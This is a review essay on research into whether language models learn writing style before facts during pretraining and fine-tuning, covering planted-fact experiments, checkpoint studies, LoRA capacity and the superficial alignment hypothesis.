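Language models, like people, can recognise a fact that they cannot recall, so when a fact counts as learned depends on the test used. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) invented 150 facts, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease, and fine-tuned eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on ten paraphrases of each. After every pass through the data, they tested recall ("What is the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari disease?") and recognition ("Is Hoibalbali the cure?"). The recognition score also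 counted whether the model rejected wrong answers, so a model that always said yes would score only 50 percent.

Every model learned to recognise facts before it could recall them. For a time, recognition was well above chance while recall was close to zero. The gap usually closed with more training, but one of the smaller models still had it at the end. The training loss fell steadily throughout, with no visible change when the gap opened or closed.

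Recognition also lasted longer than recall. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, recall collapsed quickly, while recognition declined slowly and settled at a higher level. When they trained the models on a changed answer to an old question, the models produced the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct too.

Davidson and colleagues planted their facts by fine-tuning pretrained models, and they acknowledge that a direct test at the scale of pretraining is still missing. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) come closer to such a test in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*. They followed 230 real facts, such as the locations of landmarks and company headquarters, through 105 checkpoints of OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They took all but five of the checkpoints from the main stage of pretraining. They tested each fact in six ways, including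 completing a sentence, answering an open question, choosing from a list and judging whether a statement was true.

If a model kept each fact in a single store, a fact it could give in one format should also be available in any other format it had learned to handle. In 47.9 percent of the 1,031 testable cases, the fact had not appeared in the other format by the time it should have. Facts that the model could produce generally carried over to the other formats, but it often could not produce facts that it could pick out or verify. This fits the idea that recognition requires less than recall, though the test did not directly measure which came first for each fact.

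The gap between recognition and recall complicates the RoBERTa results. RoBERTa could often pass a grammar test just by preferring the correct sentence in a pair, which is close to recognition. To pass a factual test, it had to rank the right word above every other word in its vocabulary, which is recall. The format of the questions could therefore explain some of the delay in learning facts. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because many common-sense tests also asked the model to choose between whole sentences, and it was slow to learn those too. A fair comparison of style and facts would need to use the same format for both. For example, a model that can write in a doctor's tone but can only recognise the right diagnosis has not necessarily learned tone first, because recalling the diagnosis may be a harder task.

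### Facts that models learn and then lose

Single examples show that a model can lose what it has learned, so the idea of a learning order can be misleading. *LensLapse* (Okada, Sakai and Watanabe, 2026) describes a browser tool that displays a model's predictions at each checkpoint. In Pythia-70M, a very small model, the right ending for a line of code became the top prediction at step 1,000. The endings of two common phrases followed at steps 2,000 and 3,000. "Tokyo" became the top prediction for the capital of Japan at step 8,000, and "Washington" became the top prediction for another factual prompt at step 32,000.

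These results rest on one or two prompts of each kind, so they can only illustrate the apparent progression from form to fact. The model's factual predictions were also unstable. "Tokyo" was the top prediction at only 10 of the 38 checkpoints, and it was not the top prediction for most of the period between steps 12,000 and 56,000. The model learned to complete "Water is made of hydrogen and" with "oxygen" by step 8,000 but no longer did so by the end of training. Size did not have a simple effect either, since a model twice as large took until step 32,000 to learn "Tokyo", four times as long.

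Larger samples of facts show the same instability. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained models on Wikipedia after labelling the people, places and things mentioned in each passage, including mentions such as "the team" or "he". The labels let them count how often a fact's subject and answer appeared together between one test and the next. Their one-billion-parameter model both learned and forgot common facts more often than rare ones. It forgot about 5 percent of facts even when they appeared in over 1,000 passages, and it learned about 8 percent of those that appeared in ten or fewer.

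The loss may not reflect any of this. *Neurograf v1* (2026), a report on five Romanian language models, tracks their scores on a quiz of 1,000 factual questions. The scores sometimes rose or fell by several percentage points from one checkpoint to the next, while the models' average ability to predict text kept improving smoothly.

Gains and losses of this size matter for any study that dates learning by the first checkpoint to pass a threshold. By that rule, Pythia-70M learned "Tokyo" at step 8,000, although it gave a different top prediction at most checkpoints over the next 48,000 steps. A stricter rule counts something as learned only when its score stays above the threshold for several checkpoints in a row. Liu and colleagues applied this rule to the 91 tasks, requiring three checkpoints in a row, and the average correlation between models was 0.79, almost the same as before. The order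 in which models learn broad skills therefore seems fairly robust to temporary losses, but the order for individual facts is much less secure because each fact depends on a single answer that can change from one checkpoint to the next.

Counts from Wikipedia suggest that frequency partly explains why the model learned some facts before others, but it learned some facts of similar frequency at different times. It learned the most facts about people's religions between steps 60,000 and 80,000, and the most facts about countries between steps 80,000 and 100,000. The wording of the passages may also have mattered. Among facts that appeared more than 1,000 times, those the model answered correctly had a larger share of passages that named both the subject and the answer, instead of using a pronoun or a nickname. Gottesman and colleagues did not change the text, so they could not tell whether the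 explicit names caused the learning.

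## Experiments that plant new facts in training text

Researchers can invent facts and add them to the training text to test whether models learn simple patterns first because they are simple or only because they are common. They know that the facts are new to the model, and they control how often each one appears and how it is worded.

### A population of invented people

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small transformers entirely on biographies of fictional people. Each person has a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birthplace, university, degree subject, employer and current city. James Frida Zhu, for example, comes from Shanghai and has a degree in statistics. The researchers prepared 25 sentence templates for each attribute, such as "[name] is a native of [city]". Each biography contains one completed sentence per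 attribute, in random order.

For each person, the researchers trained on 20 of the 25 templates and kept the other five for testing, so the model could not pass by remembering a sentence it had seen about that person. Every template names the person and the type of attribute before giving the answer. After "James Frida Zhu holds a degree in", only knowledge about Zhu can make "Statistics" more likely than any other subject.

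This design sets an exact boundary between learning about people in general and learning about Zhu. There are 100 possible degree subjects. A model that has learned the list, but nothing about Zhu, can do no better than give each subject a probability of 0.01, for a loss of ln 100, or about 4.6. Zucchet and colleagues calculated the equivalent loss for each of the six attributes and called the average the no-knowledge baseline. A model with a lower loss must have learned something about particular people.

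### Three phases

Learning went through three phases. In the first, very short phase, the loss on the answers fell to the no-knowledge baseline as the model learned that "is a native of" is followed by a city and which cities were possible. In the second, the loss stayed at that baseline and accuracy stayed close to zero. In the third, the model gradually learned which answers belonged to which person. The same phases appeared with different learning rates, batch sizes and model sizes, and in a recurrent network without attention.

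The plateau lasted longer when there were more people. Zucchet and colleagues fitted a formula in which it ends after about 0.43 × N^0.81 training steps, where N is the number of people. That gives roughly 3,400 steps for 64,000 people, and doubling the population makes the plateau about 75 percent longer. Each person appears less often in a larger population, so the frequency of appearance affects how long the plateau lasts.

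A model on the plateau should be able to write a fluent biography with the right kind of answer in every slot but nearly every answer wrong. This is a clearer case of learning form before fact than the checkpoint studies, because the line between form and fact is exact and the test format stays the same throughout. It still does not test style directly, because the templates did not vary in tone and knowing which universities exist is itself a kind of knowledge.

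*Facts in Stats* (Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis, 2025) separately measured how well tiny transformers learned textual patterns and facts. The models were trained on sequences of 50 abstract tokens. Most of the tokens were filler, each depending on the one before it, but two positions held a "fact", a pair of tokens that always went together. The models learned where the second token of a fact belonged before they learned which token it was. They also learned the same facts more slowly when the filler was more complicated, so a model can be late to learn a fact because the text around it is hard to predict.

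### What changes during the plateau

The network changes during the plateau, even though the scores hardly move. A transformer's attention determines how much each position in a text draws on earlier positions. When the model recalls a fact about Zhu, the early attention layers combine the parts of the name. The middle feed-forward layers then act like a lookup table, retrieving what the network has stored under that name. Late attention layers carry the requested attribute to the position where the model predicts the answer.

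Zucchet and colleagues argue that the late attention step is the bottleneck. Until the network develops that step, an error in predicting "Statistics" mostly changes how it processes the words "holds a degree in" and has little effect on what it stores under Zhu's name.

To test this, they saved copies of a model at several points in training. They then trained new models from scratch, forcing each to use the attention patterns of one saved copy. Models given patterns from later in the plateau learned faster, and those given patterns from after the plateau had no plateau. The original model had therefore been making progress during the plateau, even though its accuracy did not show it.

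Attention patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 made learning slower than those of an untrained network did. By then the model was attending more to the words that identify the attribute, which are enough to predict a plausible answer, and less to the name. Learning the general pattern had temporarily made the specific facts harder to learn. This is not gradient starvation, because the model's error on "Statistics" is still large and produces a strong training signal, though the signal goes largely to the wrong words.

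### Uneven data shorten the plateau

In the experiments described so far, every person appeared equally often. Zucchet and colleagues then made the frequency of the i-th person proportional to i^−α, so that α = 0 gives everyone the same frequency and α = 1 strongly favours a few people. The plateau was shortest with α between 0.6 and 0.8, whatever the population size. The researchers attribute this to the model building its recall circuits on the people who appear most often, then using the same circuits for everyone else. However, the model learns about the rare people more slowly after the plateau.

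Changing the mix of people in the data during training avoids much of this delay. The researchers trained a model on a subset of people first, then on all 128,000, and it reached 94.9 percent accuracy in 16,000 steps. Training only on a smaller group did not work as well. A model trained on 83,000 people got 97.7 percent of their attributes right, which is only about 63 percent of the attributes for all 128,000. The delay between learning form and learning facts therefore depends partly on how developers arrange the data.

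### Hallucinations arrive with knowledge

The researchers also tested the model on 16,000 people who never appeared in training. The lowest loss it could achieve on them was the no-knowledge baseline, which required spreading its probability over all the possible answers. Shortly after the plateau, as the model began to learn about the people in its training data, its loss on the unseen people rose above this baseline because it had started to give high probabilities to particular wrong answers.

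Suppose the model gives "Chemistry" a probability of 0.9 for someone who studied law but wasn't in its training data, and divides the remaining 0.1 equally among the other 99 subjects. Its loss is then about 6.9, compared with 4.6 if it gave all 100 subjects equal probability. Zucchet and colleagues call such overconfident predictions hallucinations. The model was less confident about people who weren't in its training data than about those who were, so its probabilities still gave some indication of whether it had any basis for an answer.

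In this experiment, the model became falsely confident as it gained real knowledge. Earlier, when it had learned how to write but not what was true, it was guessing, but its probabilities correctly reflected its ignorance. Its confident hallucinations were therefore not left over from that early stage. A reader can't tell a guess from a confident claim in a single sentence, because "She holds a degree in Chemistry" looks the same whether the model drew the subject at random or gave it a probability of 0.9.

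### Each exposure adds a little, then fades

These biographies were the model's entire training text. In an earlier experiment, *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), Chang, Park and colleagues inserted invented passages into the normal pretraining data of a real language model, OLMo. They resumed training from saved checkpoints and added 120 passages, including one about the Zorgon-Calidus government of Mars. Some passages appeared once, and others appeared ten times, 100 steps apart, either in identical wording or in a new paraphrase each time.

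The researchers measured the log-probability of key phrases after every step. It jumped after each exposure, then declined until the next one. The model forgot quickly at first and then more slowly, losing about as much between 10 and 100 steps after the peak as between 100 and 1,000. Knowledge built up only because each new exposure came before the model had lost all of the previous gain.

Chang and colleagues suggest that this creates a threshold. If a fact appears so rarely that its gain in probability disappears between exposures, the model may never learn it, however long training lasts. Common features of style appear often enough to avoid this problem. The idea remains a hypothesis, because the researchers measured probabilities and did not check what answers the model wrote, and a phrase can become much more probable without becoming the model's answer.

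Learning the wording of a passage also differed from learning its meaning. Each exposure raised the probability of the exact sentence most, a paraphrase less, and a conclusion that combined several sentences least. When the model saw a new paraphrase each time, the gap between the exact sentence and its paraphrase almost disappeared. Repeating identical text produced larger immediate increases, but the model forgot faster, and by 2,000 steps the two methods had produced similar gains.

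Forgetting was more severe when Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their biography model on new people only. Accuracy on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the model had learned much about the new ones. The attention patterns barely changed, which suggests that fine-tuning damaged the stored facts but left the model's general method of recall intact. Mixing some of the old biographies into the new data reduced the forgetting.

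### Equal exposure, deeper evidence

None of these results rules out the possibility that learning order only reflects frequency. Ruling this out requires comparing facts that appear equally often but differ in how hard the evidence for them is to use. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, ran this experiment with two artificial languages.

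Each fact had a correct answer and a competing one. With shallow evidence, simple statistics of the text were enough to favour the correct answer. With deep evidence, those statistics favoured neither answer, so the model had to use a more complex relationship. One language required it to refer back to a distant part of the text. The other used parity, meaning whether a count is odd or even. If an answer depends on whether an odd number of four cues are present, knowing any three of them doesn't help predict it.

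Picozzi randomly assigned matched facts to the two kinds of evidence, then swapped the assignments in a paired run. Both runs had the same starting weights, sequence of training batches and number of exposures to each fact. The 96 runs used four-layer transformers of three designs, modelled on GPT-2, GPT-NeoX and Llama. A fact counted as learned at the first step after which the correct answer stayed at least about twice as probable as its competitor.

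Deep evidence delayed learning in every design in both languages. Facts with deep evidence took 1.75 to 2.02 times as many steps to learn as facts with shallow evidence in the back-reference language, and 2.31 to 2.86 times as many in the parity language. When Picozzi shuffled the "shallow" and "deep" labels as a check, the delay disappeared. The effect was larger in a separate test with five levels of depth, where facts with the deepest evidence took about 4.3 times as many steps as those with the shallowest. That figure is for facts learned early, between the 10th and 20th percentiles of learning time.

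This is the strongest reply to the frequency objection, because frequency cannot explain a delay between facts that appear equally often. One version of the objection may survive, however, because the patterns a model might use to learn those facts may not appear equally often. If four cues are independent and each is present half the time, any one cue is present in eight examples out of 16 on average, while any particular combination of the four occurs in only one.

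The delays are also modest compared with the differences in frequency in real text. In the Wikipedia study, some facts appeared at least a hundred times as often as others, which could easily mask a two- to fourfold delay from depth. The experiment also used small models and artificial languages, and both kinds of evidence supported facts rather than style. It shows that complexity can delay learning, but it supports style before substance only where the style is shallower than the facts, which may not be true of a sonnet's rhyme scheme.

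Picozzi also tried to predict when Pythia models would learn real associations from their training text. The prediction used counts of single words, pairs and triples to measure how strongly the text favoured the right answer over an alternative. It was typically off by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9 in training steps. For the two smaller models, it was clearly more accurate than assuming that a model learns every fact at the same time, but for the largest, which had 410 million parameters, it was barely more accurate. Simple counts therefore help somewhat to predict the order of learning, but leave much of the timing unexplained.

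### Repeating a sentence without learning to use it

How a fact is presented in training text can matter as much as how often it appears. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters invented facts, such as that Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. They trained some models repeatedly on the same statement in two fixed formats, and others on 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact.

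The researchers then asked new questions and scored each answer in two ways. One question was whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Strict scoring required the correct conclusion, that the vessel would melt. Lenient scoring also accepted answers that only stated the relevant fact, that Zorvathine melts below −10 °C. The difference between the two scores measures how often a model states a fact but fails to use it.

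Lenient accuracy was 26 to 28 percentage points higher than strict accuracy after training on repeated statements, but only 3 to 4 points higher after training on varied examples. This held for both model sizes with low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA), which trains a small set of added parameters, and for the smaller model when the researchers trained all its parameters.

O'Neill and colleagues extended training on repeated statements of a fact from 24 steps to 192, but the models became no more consistent at applying it. Training for the same 192 steps on 24 different restatements and recall questions cut the gap from 27.4 points to 5.4, even though the models saw no worked conclusions.

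The gap is therefore weak evidence about the order of learning. If the model learned the wording first and the ability to use it later, longer training should have narrowed the gap. The gap does show that a model can state a fact correctly without being able to draw a simple conclusion from it. Such a model has learned more than style, because its statement contains the fact, but anyone who tested it only by asking it to repeat the fact would overestimate what it can do with it.

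Behnia and colleagues found a similar failure when each fact appeared in only one of ten kinds of filler text. The models recalled the facts almost perfectly in the familiar setting but failed in unfamiliar ones under two of the three arrangements tested, and more training did not help. With about the same total number of exposures, spreading the facts over more settings slowed learning at first but eventually gave the best results.

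Varied examples also reduced forgetting. O'Neill and colleagues taught a model 20 facts one after another, then asked about the first 19. Strict accuracy was 1 percent after repeated statements and 46 percent after varied examples. Teaching the later facts with varied examples raised accuracy on an earlier fact by about 38 points, while how the model had learned the earlier fact made no clear difference. Repeated statements also changed the model's weights more, which may explain part of the extra forgetting.

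When the models trained on repeated statements failed every question about a fact, its original sentence still typically kept about 69 percent of the log-probability it had gained in training. In about the same share of their wrong answers, the models gave content from a fact they had learned later. The models kept some trace of the wording after they lost the ability to answer with it, but the probability of one sentence cannot show whether the fact itself was still recoverable.

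## Style, topic and facts measured during fine-tuning

Zhang and Wu trained general-purpose models on biomedical abstracts and tracked how strongly the models came to favour academic prose, biomedical topics and correct facts. Their study is the most direct test of whether style comes first in fine-tuning, because it measured style, topic and facts separately in the same models, while none of the experiments with planted facts measured style.

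### One abstract, several rewrites

Zhang and Wu drew 1,000 documents from PubMed, a database of biomedical abstracts, and 1,000 from C4, a large collection of web text. They had ChatGPT rewrite each document several times, with instructions to change only its style, only its topic or only its facts.

One of the abstracts reports whether a Covid vaccine produced an immune response in 148 kidney transplant patients, 15 of whom had also received a pancreas. The version with a new topic replaces the patients with 148 artists trying out greyscale, but keeps the academic tone and many of the numbers. The casual version begins "So, here's the deal", and another version is a rap. For the version with false facts, ChatGPT replaced biomedical terms with random ones, so the patients receive an HIV vaccine and have transplanted brains. The C4 documents got a biomedical topic, an academic style or scrambled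 facts.

The researchers measured the probability each model assigned to each version, without asking the models questions about the versions.

### From losses to a likelihood ratio

If two versions of a text differ only in style, any difference in their probability reflects the model's preference between the styles. Averaging over many pairs smooths out the quirks of individual documents:

log [p(academic) / p(casual)] ≈ average log p(original) − average log p(casual rewrite)

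Loss is the negative of log-probability, so the order of subtraction reverses when the formula uses losses:

log [p(academic) / p(casual)] ≈ loss(casual rewrite) − loss(original)

A positive result means the model favours academic style. The table below gives invented losses per token for a model before and after fine-tuning on abstracts.

| Version | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 1.75 | 1.55 |
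| Casual rewrites | 1.85 | 1.95 |
| Rewrites with false facts | 2.25 | 2.10 |

The log-ratio of academic to casual style rises by 0.30 during fine-tuning, from 1.85 − 1.75 = 0.10 to 1.95 − 1.55 = 0.40. The log-ratio of true to false facts rises by 0.05, from 2.25 − 1.75 = 0.50 to 2.10 − 1.55 = 0.55. Fine-tuning therefore raises the style log-ratio six times as much as the fact log-ratio. The fact log-ratio was higher at the start, but its starting value came from pretraining, so only the changes are evidence about fine-tuning.

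The subtraction also removes whatever the two versions have in common. If the model learns a fact that appears in both the original and the casual rewrite, both losses should fall by about the same amount, leaving the style ratio unchanged. Similarly, learning the right tone and topic can lower the loss on the false versions without changing the factual ratio.

This works only if style and facts are roughly independent once the topic is fixed, which Zhang and Wu assume. They did check that topic and style were independent. The preference for biomedical topics grew by similar amounts across styles, and the preference for academic style grew by similar amounts across topics, except with very small training sets.

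### Style shifts first at the start of a document

Zhang and Wu fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, LLaMA 2 7B and LLaMA 2 13B on sets of up to one million abstracts. In all three models, the style and topic ratios rose much faster than the factual ratio. The style ratio rose more when academic prose was compared with rap than with casual writing, as one would expect, since rap is further from the style of the abstracts.

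Most of the early change came in the first ten tokens of a document, where LLaMA 2 13B learned to favour academic style and biomedical topics within 1,000 to 10,000 abstracts. A thousand abstracts is very little training, only about 16 batches of the size the researchers used. Beyond the hundredth token, the shifts in style and topic were much weaker but kept increasing as the training set grew. Factual knowledge improved slowly and about equally at every position.

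Context can explain the difference between early and late tokens. At the start of a document, a model has no earlier text to base its predictions on, so it relies on its defaults, which fine-tuning quickly shifts toward abstracts. After a hundred tokens of rap, the text already indicates the style, so this shift has little effect on the model's predictions. The fast change is therefore mainly a change in the model's default style, and its effect should be greatest when the model writes without a prompt.

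Over whole documents, the evidence about order is less clear. Most of the ratios each rose by a roughly constant amount with every tenfold increase in training data. Two such curves that start together reach half of their final height together, even if one rises much further, so style and facts might show no order if "learned" means reaching a set fraction of the final value. Their rates of change are also hard to compare. A casual rewrite changes words throughout a document, while a false version changes only some terms, so averaging over all tokens dilutes the factual ratio. The best evidence that style came first is in the opening tokens, where most of the shift in style was over by 10,000 abstracts, while facts were still improving at a million.

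### Facts need more trainable parameters

Zhang and Wu also used low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) to limit how much LLaMA 2 7B could change. Full fine-tuning of a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns can adjust about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA freezes that matrix and adds the product of two thin matrices to it, one with r columns and the other with r rows. At rank r = 1, the two thin matrices contain only 8,192 trainable numbers.

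Zhang and Wu compared full fine-tuning with low-rank fine-tuning at ranks 8, 2 and 1. Even at rank 1, style and topic shifted about as much as they did with full fine-tuning. With large training sets, however, the low-rank models fell well behind full fine-tuning on the factual ratio. Zhang and Wu conclude that style and topic are simple features that a model can adopt through a small adjustment, while factual knowledge consists of many complex patterns.

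Later work on LoRA supports the link between rank and factual learning. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) finds that the added parameters can hold only a limited amount of new knowledge, and that the limit rises with rank. But a low rank does not always reduce factual learning by much. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026), the lowest-rank versions of a one-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than full training on questions about the news, while higher-rank versions matched or slightly exceeded it.

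However, facts may need more parameters than style because there are more of them to learn, not because any single fact is complex. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) estimates that LoRA stores about 2.0 to 2.5 bits per trainable parameter in Qwen2.5 models. Choosing one of ten familiar styles takes about 3.3 bits (log₂ 10), while learning 1,000 unrelated facts, each with 100 equally likely answers, takes about 6,600 bits. A low-rank model could therefore run out of room for the facts in a million abstracts even if each fact were as simple as the choice of style.

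### Higher learning rates change style more

When Zhang and Wu raised the learning rate, the shifts in style and topic grew with no sign of levelling off, but factual learning stayed about the same. Higher rates also damaged general ability. LLaMA 2 7B scored 46.6 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on a million abstracts, it scored 46.5 percent at the lowest of three learning rates and 42.1 percent at the highest, which was nearly seven times the lowest.

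Style and topic also accounted for most of the models' apparent forgetting. Loss on ordinary web text rose as training on abstracts continued, mainly because the models' predictions became biased toward the abstracts' topic and style. Mixing some Wikipedia text into the training data reduced this bias only modestly.

A model whose loss on casual web text has risen may still be able to write casually. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the difference between suppressing an output and losing the knowledge behind it. They pretrained small transformers on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped producing sequences that used the omitted rules. But when those rules appeared in the context, the models could still interpret them and predict what came next,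 and they lost this ability only after far more training.

Suppression and the loss of underlying knowledge also responded differently to the learning rate. Halving it should make suppression take about twice as long and the loss about four times as long. Luo and colleagues found a similar gap in a model pretrained on two languages and fine-tuned on one. If the same holds for style, a model fine-tuned on abstracts would stop writing casually by default long before it lost the ability to do so.

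### Limits of the rewriting test

The models in Zhang and Wu's study could already write academic prose, since their pretraining data included plenty of it. Fine-tuning only had to make a familiar style more likely, whereas many of the biomedical facts may have been new. Zhang and Wu acknowledge that this could explain part of the difference in learning speed. A fairer test would teach the models an unfamiliar style, such as an invented system of honorifics, alongside unfamiliar facts.

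Frequency is another confounder, as it is in pretraining. Zhang and Wu did not control how often the training abstracts stated the facts in the test documents, so their results cannot show whether facts were learned slowly because they are complex or because each one is rare.

Human annotators checked 100 rewrites of each kind and judged between 93 and 100 of them fully successful. But a change of style can still remove a detail, as when the casual rewrite lost the meaning of "extramedullary". The factual ratio also partly measures plausibility, because a model may assign a low probability to a false version that mentions a brain transplant just because the phrase is odd, even if it has learned nothing about the study.

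To check the factual ratio, Zhang and Wu compared it with scores on six sets of medical and biological exam questions. The two rose together, but the average score went from 47.1 percent before fine-tuning to only 48.7 percent after a million abstracts, so the exam results are weak support for the ratio. Zhang and Wu also repeated the main experiment with court opinions and with reviews of car products. Facts again changed more slowly than style and topic, although style shifted less for the reviews, whose style was already more varied.

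### Tests on newer models

No direct replication on newer models seems to have appeared by late 2026. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, training eight Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 assistant models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on German medical web text. They saved 18 checkpoints of each model and merged each checkpoint with the original model so that the merged model would still follow instructions.

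They measured medical knowledge with multiple-choice exams. To measure the quality of written answers, they had GPT-5-mini compare each checkpoint's answers to 216 medical prompts with the original model's. They then fitted a curve to each set of scores:

y(x) = y₀ + (A − y₀)(1 − e^(−x/τ))

Here x is the number of training tokens, y₀ is the starting score, A is the level the curve approaches, and τ sets how quickly the curve approaches it. The curve completes 90 percent of its rise at x = τ ln 10, or about 2.3τ.

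The median model reached that point after 1.7 billion tokens for answer quality and 3.5 billion for exam accuracy. Answer quality reached it first in five of the six models for which both curves fitted well. The difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06), and Doll and colleagues describe it as a consistent tendency without claiming a precise ratio.

The score for answer quality covers more than style, because the judge's instructions mentioned correctness as well as clarity. Doll and colleagues therefore had the judge score separate aspects of each answer. In the Qwen2.5 family, clarity, engagement and helpfulness rose early and levelled off, while factuality kept improving, most clearly in the models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Helpfulness is a doubtful measure of style, since a wrong medical answer is rarely helpful. They also compared, without a judge, how often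 each token appeared in the answers before and after training. In the five models where the curve fitted these data well, 90 percent of the change took a median of 1.9 billion training tokens, close to the figure for answer quality.

These results support the general pattern but not a fixed timetable. Zhang and Wu's largest training set contained fewer than one billion tokens, so their experiment would have ended before the median Qwen model reached 90 percent of its gain in either answer quality or exam accuracy.

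### Teaching tone and teaching the news

*From Style to Facts* (Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab, 2025) argues that there is no fundamental divide between style and facts in fine-tuning, although developers often say that it is good for changing a model's style and bad for teaching it facts. The paper begins with two experiments on Gemini 1.5 Pro that seem to confirm the developers' view.

In one experiment, researchers rewrote short conversations in ten tones, including formal, sarcastic and melancholic, and fine-tuned a separate model on each tone. Another model then matched ten answers to the ten tones with 96.3 percent accuracy, compared with about 10 percent for guessing. In a second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned models on 259 Wikipedia articles about weather and sports in 2024, after Gemini's training data ended. The models answered only 11 percent of questions about the articles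 correctly.

The two tasks also differ in how much the models had to learn and how closely the training data resembled the test. The researchers estimate that learning a tone takes about 5 bits of information, while the articles contain hundreds of facts, many of them numbers. The models learned tone from conversations like those in the test, but had to learn the news from articles and then answer questions about it.

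Zhao and colleagues varied these factors in a much larger experiment, training nearly 700 versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash and testing each in six ways. The models learned 20, 200 or 4,000 facts about real things, fictional things or a persona for the model to adopt, such as a park ranger. The facts were numerical, categorical or emotional, and the training text presented them as questions and answers, articles, role-play or worked reasoning. Each fact had about the same amount of training text in every format.

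The format of the training text made a large difference. Questions and answers generally worked best, and articles were among the least effective. Training on questions and answers even beat training on articles when the test was to fill in a blank in an article. The exception was multi-step reasoning, where training on reasoning examples worked best, though accuracy remained fairly low.

Numbers were harder to learn than categories. When asked how many donors a campaign had, one model answered 912 instead of 578. Such answers nearly always had the right order of magnitude, so the models had learned roughly what kind of number to give, but not the number itself. Accuracy also fell as the number of facts rose, even though the researchers increased the training text in proportion and trained for longer.

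After accounting for these factors, Zhao and colleagues found no clear advantage for facts about the model's own persona over facts about the outside world. They concluded that teaching a model about an event is not fundamentally harder than teaching it a writing style.

That conclusion goes somewhat further than the experiment supports. Most persona facts, such as how many miles of trails the ranger knows, are not about style. The emotional facts are closer to style (one is that the ranger speaks in an energetic tone), and models learned them at least as easily as categorical facts. But the persona models trained only on role-play conversations, so that comparison covers just one format. The researchers also tested only finished models, so they could not see whether a model learned tone before facts.

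Their results are still a good reason to question Zhang and Wu's explanation. The biomedical abstracts repeated one familiar style in every document, but spread a huge number of facts thinly through article-like prose. This would favour style even if style and facts were equally easy to learn. Neither study ran the decisive experiment, which would teach one style and one fact with the same amount of information, the same number of repetitions and the same format, and test the model throughout training.

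### How true facts can teach a model to guess

Fine-tuning a model on true facts can make it less accurate about other facts it learned in pretraining. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) found in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* that this depends on how well the model had already learned the fine-tuning facts. If it had learned them poorly, fine-tuning can teach it to give a generic, plausible answer, such as "actor" whenever someone asks for a person's occupation.

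They proved how this could happen in a transformer with a single attention layer. To answer a question about someone's occupation, the model combines information from the person's name with information from the words that ask for an occupation. Attention sets the weight on each source, and training moves weight towards whichever source favours the correct answer more.

Suppose, for illustration, that "actor" and "chemist" are the only possible answers, and that the word "occupation" alone gives "actor" a lead of 2 points. The model has stored a lot about the actor Vanessa Angel, and her name gives "actor" a lead of 4, so training on the question about her moves attention towards her name. It has stored little about the actor Edwin Wallock, whose name gives a lead of only 0.5, so training on the question about him moves attention towards "occupation". Because every question about occupations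 contains that word, the model's attention to all names then falls. It may start to answer "actor" for a chemist, even though its stored knowledge about the chemist has not changed.

To test this in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, Ghosal and colleagues built two training sets, one about well-known subjects and one about obscure ones. The answer to every training question was "USA", "soccer" or "actor", and no test question had any of those answers. The original model got 20.1 percent right. Training on well-known subjects raised this to 44.5 percent, and training on obscure ones to 37.4 percent. Both sets probably helped by teaching the model to answer in the expected way. Models trained on the obscure set paid less attention to the subject's name, as the theory predicts.

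The two models did about equally well on the best-known fifth of the test subjects, and the gap between them came from less familiar ones. In a separate artificial experiment, the same problem appeared even though the model had seen every fact in pretraining and could still recall it in the original format. More pretraining narrowed the gap, which suggests that a model needs to know a fact well, not just have seen it, for training on it to encourage recall.

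The effect also appeared in ordinary question sets. On history questions from MMLU, the Llama model scored 61.4 percent after training on the half of the examples it already knew best, 55.6 percent after training on the other half, and 58.8 percent after training on all of them. Adding the other half lowered accuracy even though its answers were true, because on those examples the model could learn to make a plausible guess more easily than to recall the answer.

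## How much of post-training is a change of style

Comparing a base model with its post-trained version can show how much post-training changed and which abilities the base model already had, but not which of two things the model learned first. Much of this evidence comes from a dispute over a hypothesis published in 2023.

### A thousand examples

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model learns nearly all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining. Under this hypothesis, alignment teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users", meaning which of the formats it can already write. A fairly small set of examples should then be enough to align a model.

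The researchers tested this by fine-tuning LLaMA 65B, a base model, on 1,000 examples containing about 750,000 tokens. They called the resulting model LIMA. Three quarters of the examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. The questions varied widely, but the answers all had the style of a helpful assistant. Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other models available in April 2023. In 43 percent of cases, they either preferred LIMA's answer to GPT-4's or thought that neither was significantly better. They usually preferred LIMA's answers to those of a version of the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

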